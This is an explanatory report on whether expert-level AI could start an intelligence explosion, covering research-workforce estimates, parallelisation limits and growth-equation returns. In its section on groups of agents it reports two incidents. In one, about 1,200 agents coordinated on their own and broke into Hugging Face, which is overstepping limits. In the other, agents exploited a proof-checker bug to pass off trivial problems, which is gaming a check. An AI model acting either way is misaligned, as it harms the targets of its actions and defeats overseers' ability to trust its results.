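# Could expert-level AI start an intelligence explosion, and would training on human data hold it back?

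## What the question is, and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. This definition specifies the pace of progress, but not how long the acceleration lasts or whether the resulting systems are far more intelligent than people. Toby Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford University, shares a rule of thumb from his colleague Tom Davidson in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. It suggests perhaps five years of AI progress in one calendar year, followed by a plateau. Ord calls the figure guesswork. Such a year would count as an intelligence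 explosion, even though progress would not accelerate without limit.

Recursive self-improvement is a broader term than intelligence explosion. It covers any loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones, whether or not progress speeds up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where people still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out. In one early case, a Google DeepMind system found a slightly faster way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. Ord's offhand guess is that this made the next generation of AI chips about one part in a thousand faster, which counts as recursive self-improvement but is nowhere near an explosion. The loop has tightened since then, and AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, but such a loop can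 run for years without speeding up progress much.

### Good's argument and a weaker premise

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it should be able to design something better than itself. Good thought this would lead to an explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

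An intelligence explosion depends on a repeated process that Ord spells out and Good did not. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work in general, and therefore at AI research.

Good's argument depends almost entirely on its opening definition, which assumes a machine already well beyond the human range. Human researchers would have to build that machine without any help from the self-improvement loop. Without this assumption, the argument does not get past its first step. A machine that only equals its builders at design amounts to one more competent researcher in a field that already employs thousands, and those thousands have not set off an explosion by themselves.

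This report considers the weaker premise. Expert-level AI means a system that does AI research tasks about as well as a good human researcher, but no better. This definition covers only the quality of the work, so such a system could still work faster than a person, cost less, or run in a very large number of copies. If expert-level AI can start an intelligence explosion, it must be because of those differences or because of improvements the systems make to their successors. Real systems' abilities are also less even than the definition implies. Ord places today's models "on the lower outskirts of the human level at a lot of things", and they are well above the human level at others.

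Good's successors had already begun to lower the level of ability they thought an intelligence explosion would need to start. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of AI, proposed that a system below human level overall might be enough if it was good at improving its own code. As Ord retells it to 80,000 Hours, someone would run the improving program on its own source code, leave it in a loop for a day, and come back to a superintelligence. AI companies now describe a slower process with no single starting moment. Thousands of human researchers work alongside AI systems that contribute a little at first and then more, until perhaps the systems are doing most of the work. There may well be a period in which AI does research at roughly the level of the people beside it, and the question is what happens to the pace of progress then.

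Informed people disagree about the likely outcome, partly because they are answering different questions. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, hold that preliminary evidence points to a possible explosion. Ord thinks an explosion is unlikely but credible enough to worry about. He mainly doubts whether AI can do the hard part of research, which is working out what change to the basic design would solve a long-standing problem. He says programming is the easier part, and making it instantaneous might not change the timetable all that much. But when asked what would follow if AI could replace human researchers in all their work, Ord called an explosion "quite plausible". Much of his scepticism is therefore about whether AI will reach expert level. He is also unsure whether progress would accelerate at all after that, before levelling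 off as almost everyone expects it to eventually.

### How the systems learn

Whether expert level is also a stopping point depends on how AI systems acquire their abilities. A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights so that the model's outputs get better by some measure. Training methods differ in the measure they use and where the training material comes from, and both matter a great deal to this question.

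**Pretraining** uses text that people have written. The model receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Suppose the passage runs "She put the kettle on to make the" and the writer's next word was "tea". If the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.2, its penalty is $-\ln 0.2$, about 1.6. The training procedure then nudges the weights so that "tea" becomes likelier in that setting. At 0.3 the penalty would be about 1.2. Repeated over an enormous amount of text, this makes the average of

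$$-\ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{the tokens before it})$$

as small as the procedure can get it. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people really do continue a passage in each way, and that includes their mistakes. If one writer in ten misspells a certain word, the best possible predictor gives the misspelling a probability of one in ten. The product of this stage is a base model, which knows a great deal but will as happily continue a question with more questions as answer it.

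**Fine-tuning on demonstrations** continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A programmer might write a request for help with failing code, followed by the reply a patient colleague would give. After many thousands of such pairs, the model tends to reply in that manner to requests it has never seen. As in pretraining, the model learns to reproduce what a person wrote, so this report uses "imitation training" to mean both.

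**Reinforcement learning** trains a model on its own attempts. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, a model might write ten versions of a program that sorts a list of names, and each version is run on test lists whose correct order is known. If three versions pass, training adjusts the model's weights to make programs like those three more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct program. When the score comes from an automatic check like this one, or from a proof checker in mathematics, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers can also score the separate steps of the model's reasoning, as well as its final answer.

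**Exploration** is trying actions or ideas that are not in the training data and learning from the results. A delivery robot that copies human drivers' routes can at best match those drivers. If it sometimes tries an alley that none of them used, it will usually lose time but occasionally find a shortcut they couldn't have taught it. Reinforcement learning allows exploration but doesn't guarantee much of it. A model can be scored on attempts that all resemble its training text, and become more reliable while hardly trying anything new.

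**Self-play** is reinforcement learning in which the system's opponent is a copy of itself. A program for noughts and crosses can start with random moves, play itself many thousands of times, and learn which openings lose less often. The rules determine who won, so the program needs no human games or judges. Both players improve together, so the opponent is never far too weak or too strong. In a harder game, the program can also look ahead. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used a neural network to evaluate positions and guide a search through many possible continuations. This search found better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to choose those moves without searching, and repeated the process with the slightly stronger player.

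### Game-playing agents and language models

In a 2025 interview, also with 80,000 Hours, Ord uses these methods to describe how much the field had changed in a few years. In 2019, the systems that looked most like a path to general AI used reinforcement learning to play Go, StarCraft and Dota. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself and went far beyond human level. Ord says such systems could do this because a game supplies an objective measure of good play that does not depend on what any human player knows. They were also narrow. DeepMind was excited that AlphaZero, a later program in the same family, could play three games (chess, shogi and Go), but it could not handle games with chance or hidden cards.

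Language models can discuss nearly any topic that people discuss. Ord therefore calls them thousands of times more general than AlphaZero, though he admits this is hard to quantify. Their breadth comes from training on human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with only the rules of their games and went on to surpass human players.

This contrast led some people to expect that takeoff, the field's word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, would slow down somewhere near human level. A program that learns by self-play can learn from winning whether it is a beginner or stronger than any champion, so the lessons keep coming at the same rate after it passes human level. A model that learns to predict human text learns from people, so once it predicts expert writing about as well as anyone could, more expert writing can teach it little about being better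 than an expert. Going further would take a different source of improvement, and finding one might be slow and expensive. The supposed limit on what imitation training alone can produce is called the imitation ceiling. If it exists, the world could spend years with AI systems comparable to able human colleagues before any surpassed them.

That expectation holds only if the ceiling is real and today's systems are imitators, and the second condition is now only partly true. In 2026, developers pretrain frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, on human text, fine-tune them, and then put them through large amounts of reinforcement learning. According to Chan and colleagues, AI progress long relied on internet data and expert demonstrations, while more recent progress in fields such as mathematics and coding has relied on synthetic data and on models that learn from whether their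 own attempts succeed. "Imitation-trained" therefore describes only part of a current model's training. Developers seldom publish the proportions, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how large that part is.

Reinforcement learning has returned, but the situation still differs from that of 2019. Ord pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that the training signal comes mainly from problems with a known correct answer, such as hard mathematics or programs that must pass a set of tests. He was unsure how far skill at these problems would carry over to anything else, and earlier results are not encouraging. DeepMind's early work on some fifty Atari games produced a method that could learn each game, but it had to train a separate agent for every one. A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more general knowledge than those agents had, so the precedent may be a poor guide. Still,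 it is a reason not to assume that superhuman results on competition problems will automatically carry over to open-ended research.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) leave open whether AI progress will soon level off near human intelligence or continue towards systems that exceed whole organisations of people. They suggest that models might overcome a shortage of good human data fairly smoothly by training on data from their own interactions, in simulation and in the real world.

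### Two separate questions

Can expert-level systems make AI progress accelerate? Can systems built from human data surpass human experts? These questions can have different answers, though discussions of takeoff often treat them as one.

If the ceiling is real and holds systems at expert level, a company could still run many expert-level researchers at once. Their work could speed up progress, for instance by making the next systems cheaper to run and so more numerous. They might also discover the training method that gets past the ceiling, as human researchers might. Now suppose there is no ceiling, but each improvement takes so much more effort than the last that extra researchers barely keep up. Superhuman systems would then arrive at roughly the ordinary pace, and Good's original premise would come true without an explosion leading up to it.

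The two questions also call for different evidence. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much adding researchers increases research output, and on how much waiting for experiments and training runs slows the work. Economists have studied similar problems in other industries for decades. Whether AI systems can surpass experts is a question about machine learning, specifically about what knowledge or skill a model can gain from human data that the people who produced the data lacked.

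## How expert-level systems could add up to a larger research workforce

The most direct way for expert-level AI to speed up AI progress is to add researchers, and software is easier to add than people. A company that hires a human expert has to find one, outbid its rivals, and wait while the new hire learns how the company works. With an expert-level program, the company would go through that once and could then start more copies, even ten thousand, on any computers able to run them.

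A copy includes the original's memory as well as its weights. Suppose an agent (a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) has spent a week learning how a faulty training program works. The company could save the agent and start fifty copies, each retaining what the original had learned, and have each one investigate a different possible fault. Once one copy found the fault, the company could shut down the other forty-nine.

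Genewein and colleagues list other advantages that grow with computing power. Today's models can take in several books in seconds. Better hardware can make their reasoning faster, and they don't need sleep or weekends. Copies can also pool their experience. During training, a developer can average the weight changes from many copies' separate experience and give every copy the result. Sharing is cruder after training, because today's models generally keep the same weights while in use, so copies have to pass on their findings through notes, code and experiment logs, much as people do.

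### Counting the workforce

None of these advantages makes a copy better at research than the original, so a lot depends on how many a company could run. The usual estimate is a simple division:

$$\text{researcher-equivalents} = \frac{\text{tokens the developer can generate in a day}}{\text{tokens that do one researcher's day of work}}$$

A researcher-equivalent produces as much each day as one person does in a working day. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, worked out the numerator and denominator of the fraction for OpenAI. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts with press reports about the company's chips and converts the chips into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The calculation is for GPT-5, whose "active parameters" are the weights it uses for each token.

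| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for running models | 44% of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | about 480,000 |
| Computation per day | chips reach 5–30% of their theoretical speed | about $10^{25}$ operations |
| Computation per token | 50–300 billion active parameters, two operations each | 100–600 billion operations |
| Tokens per day | daily computation divided by computation per token | 10–100 trillion |

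Estimating from usage gives a similar result. ChatGPT was sending roughly 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for customers who use the model through their own software brings the total to about 20 trillion. Epoch AI's final median estimate was 19 trillion.

The denominator is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human thought. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI 80 million digital workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the same hardware would support between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90%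 interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which compares the chips with a guess at the human brain's computing power, gives only about 100,000.

Chan and colleagues apply the token method to AI research in particular. They take $10^{13}$ tokens a day for OpenAI. For a researcher's day they use $5\times10^{5}$ tokens, the average that models generated in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks:

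$$\frac{10^{13}}{5\times10^{5}} = 2\times10^{7}$$

Chan and colleagues' estimate comes to 20 million researcher-equivalents, which they say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Their main text claims more cautiously that a single developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. Their estimate doesn't independently support Epoch AI's figure, because they borrow Epoch AI's method and count the same company's computers.

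Both calculations assume that every chip OpenAI uses to run models, including those that serve customers, would be used for research. If the company used only a tenth of them for research, the 20 million would become 2 million. Multiplying the result again for speed or overnight work would count these twice, because tokens per day already include both. A copy that writes ten words a second around the clock produces about 1.15 million tokens a day, or 2.3 researcher-days, so fewer than 9 million copies would supply the 20 million researcher-equivalents.

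A more doubtful assumption is that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson question it in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from the computers used to train a model. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model does. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Over the next 100 days, the same machines could generate about 45 trillion tokens if they ran as efficiently as before, enough for some 390,000 copies at ten words a second. Eth and Davidson likewise estimated hundreds of thousands of copies for 2025, and expected many millions within a few years.

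However, the first systems to match experts might need to think for a very long time to do so. If a system needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. The companies already employ about that many researchers, so the workforce would roughly double.

### How long a shortage of copies would last

Such a shortage might not last long. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the "AI population" grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

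The tenfold figure is based partly on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about 4 cents. This drop probably overstates the gain in efficiency, because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper and companies undercut each other. Genewein and colleagues make a more conservative estimate by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for better algorithms, then rounding the product down to about tenfold growth a year.

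At 25 times a year, a developer would make up a thousandfold shortfall in a little over two years, and at ten times a year in three. An expensive first system would delay a large workforce without preventing it, as long as the trends continued and developers spent the gains on more copies. They might instead spend them on larger models, as they often have. The trends also include new chips, which have to be manufactured and paid for. Chan and colleagues expect software efficiency alone to expand a fully automated workforce a hundredfold in "months or years" at today's pace, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

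### Why a million copies don't bring a million times the progress

When two research teams discover the same algorithm, the second adds nothing new, whereas a second identical factory doubles the output of cars. The economist Trammell builds his case on this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful pieces, do them at the same time, and combine the results. Copies of one AI model are likely to duplicate work because they tend to produce the same ideas when they start from the same information. Growth models represent the loss from duplication with an exponent, λ, which the next section explains.

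Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a tenth of a project consists of steps that each depend on the result of the one before, and $N$ workers can share the rest perfectly. The project then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/N}$$

If a tenth of the work on a project must be done in sequence and the rest can be divided among workers, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast. Even a million would be slightly less than 10 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Running each copy faster does shorten the sequential steps, at least those that consist of thinking rather than waiting for an experiment. For some projects, a company would therefore do better with a hundred copies at a thousand times human speed than with a hundred thousand at human speed, even though the number of researcher-equivalents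 is the same.

AI researchers might improve on people most in how well they coordinate. New copies can start with everything the team knows, and they can read each other's code and logs without months of training. Trammell expects a large one-off jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, but he still expects there to be a limit. He argues that useful research effort at any moment can't exceed either the labour available or the labour that existing tools can divide and coordinate. Tools such as Anthropic's agent teams, which organise the work of many agents, raise the second limit. Unless these tools improve as quickly as the workforce grows, each new batch of researchers adds less than the one before.

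Even people who take an intelligence explosion seriously don't expect progress to speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. Forethought roughly guesses that the extra researchers might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two, which would make progress three to six times faster with a workforce many times larger. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. That seems right, but it is weaker evidence about going from thousands of researchers to millions, because a small team presumably does its most valuable work first.

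### Shared blind spots

Human colleagues catch each other's mistakes partly because they have different training and make different mistakes. Copies of a model have the same training. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws in research plans. If ten such reviewers miss flaws independently, all ten will miss a given flaw about once in ten million times ($0.2^{10}$).

Suppose instead that they are all copies of one model that also misses 20% of flaws. Half of those misses are flaws of a kind the model never detects, and the other half are random errors that vary from copy to copy. Every copy then misses the same 10% of flaws, and each has a 1/9 chance of missing any other flaw. The share of flaws that all $k$ copies miss is $0.1 + 0.9 \times (1/9)^k$.

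| Reviewers | Flaws missed by all, if errors are independent | Flaws missed by all, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |
| 1,000,000 | practically none | 10.0% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the first two or three copies. Much the same happens when copies average their judgements, for instance about how much a proposed change will improve a model. If the errors of any two copies have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ copies are worth only

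$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a modest correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 judges, and no number of copies is worth more than five.

These numbers are invented and don't measure real models. They also apply to judgement more than to labour. A million copies running a million different experiments can learn a great deal even if they share the same prejudices, because an experiment can prove them all wrong, though experiments can't correct a mistaken idea that no copy thinks to test. Trammell calls the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects the problem to shrink, because developers can alter a neural network far more freely than anyone can alter a brain. Fine-tuning copies in different ways might eventually make a group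 of them more varied than a human team.

### Can a group be superhuman if no member is?

Human organisations regularly do things that none of their members could do alone. Genewein and colleagues argue that groups of AI systems could take this much further, even if each system stopped improving near human level. Large human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only so many others. An AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee, so a very large group might still act on a single plan. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, amounted to superintelligence. By human-level they mean matching the median human at most cognitive tasks, so a group of expert-level systems would start from a stronger position.

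By their standard, a superintelligent system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so on virtually any problem. Ten years of work by just ten thousand experts is about 25 million working days. The 20 million researcher-equivalents from the earlier estimate would put in that many days in about 30 hours. Hardly anyone would expect them to match ten years of a field's progress in that time. Enough labour is necessary for a superhuman group but clearly isn't sufficient, because much of what the experts did in year nine depended on what they found out in year eight.

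Genewein and colleagues accept this, and say the main question may be which kinds of task a group can tackle effectively. A task divides well if many workers can try different things separately and the results are easy to check. Translating a large program into another programming language is one example, since much of it can be done file by file and tests show whether the new version works. AI has already translated Bun, a program of some 500,000 lines, in under two weeks. Searching for faster ways to run a model on existing chips is similar, because only one attempt has to succeed and timing it shows whether it did. Working out why an approach to training has stopped yielding gains is much harder to divide. It may take one new idea, and more copies will help only if one of them is likely to have it. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that even a vast number of mediocre researchers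 could not replace a single genius.

Evidence from real groups of agents is suggestive but limited. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests set up a makeshift message board, used it to coordinate, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had not asked the agents to do this. The episode shows that large numbers of agents can organise themselves. But breaking in is easy to divide among agents, because many can look for a weakness and only one has to find it. There was also no smaller group for comparison.

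The quick sharing that makes copies productive can also spread bad methods. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it on problems that were still unsolved. Some agents, however, pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

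Neither case measures how output changes as a group grows. Genewein and colleagues report that researchers have begun to study this, looking at how larger groups trade speed against total token use, and how the results depend on the task and how the group is organised. Trammell thinks the limits on parallel research have barely been studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

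## When research that improves AI speeds up and when it slows down

A larger workforce would make AI progress faster, but progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement adds research labour faster than the next improvement gets harder to find. Forethought's Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which AI systems write papers. The model starts with one system, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two systems take three months to write them. If the one after that needs eighteen, four systems take four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the number of papers needed triples while the workforce only doubles.

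Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Research still gets harder, but the workforce doubles each time, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and mathematically, infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published a more general version of this model in 1995 to explain how productivity grows in whole economies. Most models of an intelligence explosion now start from his equation:

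$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology and $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises. For AI, $A$ usually means software efficiency, which is how much AI work a fixed amount of computing hardware can do. It does not measure how intelligent the systems are. $L$ is the number of researchers, human or automated, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, doubling the number multiplies the speed by $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.6, and having a thousand times as many researchers multiplies it by about 126.

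The exponent $\beta$ accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by $A$:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls to 71% of its previous value each time $A$ doubles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot make again. They removed duplicated text from training data, and they corrected a poor balance between model size and the amount of training data.

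A fixed group of researchers therefore makes slower and slower proportional progress, and a field that grows steadily has to keep adding people. To keep the growth rate constant while $A$ doubles, $L^{\lambda}$ must rise by a factor of $2^{\beta}$, which means that $L$ must rise by a factor of $2^{\beta/\lambda}$. Economists call the ratio

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

the returns to research effort. If $r$ is 2, the field needs 41% more researchers each time its technology doubles. If $r$ is 1, it needs twice as many, and if $r$ is 0.5, four times as many. There is no duplicated effort in the toy model, so its $\lambda$ is 1. Its $r$ is then about 0.6 when each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 when it takes 1.5 times as many.

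So far $L$ has been something that companies control by hiring. Once AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of hardware $C$, the amount of labour depends on the software itself:

$$L = CA$$

Doubling the software's efficiency now doubles the number of researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

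If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as $A$ rises and progress accelerates, while if $\lambda$ is smaller, progress slows down. When they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. Progress therefore accelerates when $r > 1$. Ord uses $r$ for the whole exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$, which also passes 1 when $\lambda$ equals $\beta$ but can otherwise differ from the $r$ used here. For example, with $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $r$ is 1.4 as defined here and 1.2 in Ord's notation.

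### How quickly progress speeds up or slows down

In this model, the time $A$ takes to double is proportional to $A^{\beta-\lambda}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, that factor is $2^{-0.2}$, about 0.87, so each doubling takes 13% less time. The total time for all the doublings is a geometric series:

$$1 + 0.87 + 0.87^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-2^{-0.2}} \approx 7.7$$

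However many doublings there are, together they take at most about 7.7 times as long as the first. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $2^{0.1}$, about 1.07, so each doubling takes 7% longer than the last and the total time grows without limit. The table shows both cases, and a constant pace for comparison, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| | $\lambda=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$ ($r=1.4$) | $\lambda=\beta$ ($r=1$) | $\lambda=0.4$, $\beta=0.5$ ($r=0.8$) |
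|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5th doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 7.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 11.2 months |
| 20th doubling | 13 days | 6 months | 22.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 2.9 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| All doublings together | 3.9 years | no limit | no limit |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The accelerating case gets there in 2.9 years and the slowing case in seven. That difference is large, but progress is still rapid in the slowing case. The two cases diverge more later on.

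Progress that is slowing can still be fast for a while if it starts fast. Forethought considers a case where $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes only a month because the automated workforce is so large. Ignoring duplicated effort, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about thirty times as efficient in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to the yearly gain in AI capacity today from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

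$r$ determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up depends on $\lambda - \beta$. If $\lambda$ were 1.4 and $\beta$ were 1, $r$ would still be 1.4, but each doubling would take 24% less time than the last instead of 13%.

### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI automates any research, because the same equation should describe human research too. If a field's technology grows at a steady rate, $L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$ must be constant. That requires $\lambda$ times the growth rate of research effort to equal $\beta$ times the growth rate of technology. Rearranged, this gives

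$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of technology}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used this ratio in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study of research productivity in the US economy and in fields such as computer hardware and agriculture. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, they found an $r$ of about 0.32 for the economy as a whole. At that value, keeping growth steady takes almost nine times as much research effort each time productivity doubles. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation, its median estimate was 0.25.

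The returns in computing seem to be much higher. In earlier work, Davidson estimated an $r$ of about 7 for computer hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though Forethought warns that both may be somewhat too high. An $r$ above 1 produces acceleration only when the technology itself supplies the researchers. People did nearly all of the hardware research, and better chips didn't add chip designers, which is presumably why these high returns did not cause an explosion in hardware.

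In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied Jones's equation to several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test each proposed change and estimate how much it improves the engine's play. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests. For four other fields, they had only an average rate of software progress over several years and the number of people publishing relevant papers.

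| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.5 |

Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result than on the others. It is the only result below 1, but by only slightly more than one standard error, so it is weak evidence that software progress would slow down. For the other fields, the range of plausible values also includes 1. In computer vision, for example, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.8 and 2.4.

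Newer estimates include language models. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, published by Epoch AI) compares growth in the number of papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing with estimates of software progress. It uses Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and narrowing it using the data. The central estimates of $r$ are between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, which only just excludes 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include 1.

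Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort inside one company, OpenAI, between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year (nearly fourfold), and its staff at about 0.85 a year (more than twofold). Language-model software improved at about 1.1 a year (threefold). If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, as the company's spending suggests, the result is

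$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67\times1.3 + 0.33\times0.85} \approx 0.96$$

So the central estimate for the same technology can be above or below 1, depending on whether the researcher counts papers across a field or money and staff at one company.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for software efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In his model AI never automates research completely, and an explosion also requires the share of tasks that AI can do to grow fast enough. That second condition looks easier to meet, with returns of 3.45, although its interval (0.60 to 8.22) also includes 1. He ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and 49% of the runs ended in an explosion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI software is becoming more efficient, on which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the runs in the fifth with the slowest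 efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

### A tenfold faster pace in about 1.5 years

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. The averages across the three fields are $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of $A$ then multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, $A$ has to double

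$$\frac{\log_2 10}{0.39} \approx 8.5 \text{ times}$$

They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, because software improvements are currently doubling the efficiency of training about that often. Rounding up to nine doublings gives

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^9}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then, AI would improve as much in about five weeks as it now does in a year, which is fast enough to be an intelligence explosion.

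Chan and colleagues state that their calculation holds only if AI does all of the research, $r$ stays at its current value for more than eight doublings, useful research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, and no shortage of data or of hardware for experiments slows progress. Their estimate is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. If the first doubling took a month and a half, in line with Forethought's guess for a fully automated workforce, progress would reach ten times today's pace in four to five months.

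The value of $\lambda$, 1.40, is less cautious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other more than they duplicated each other's work. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1. The data can do little to settle this, because steady growth reveals only the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$. Doubling both exponents would fit a steady trend equally well, so their separate values probably depend a good deal on the range that Ho and Whitfill started with.

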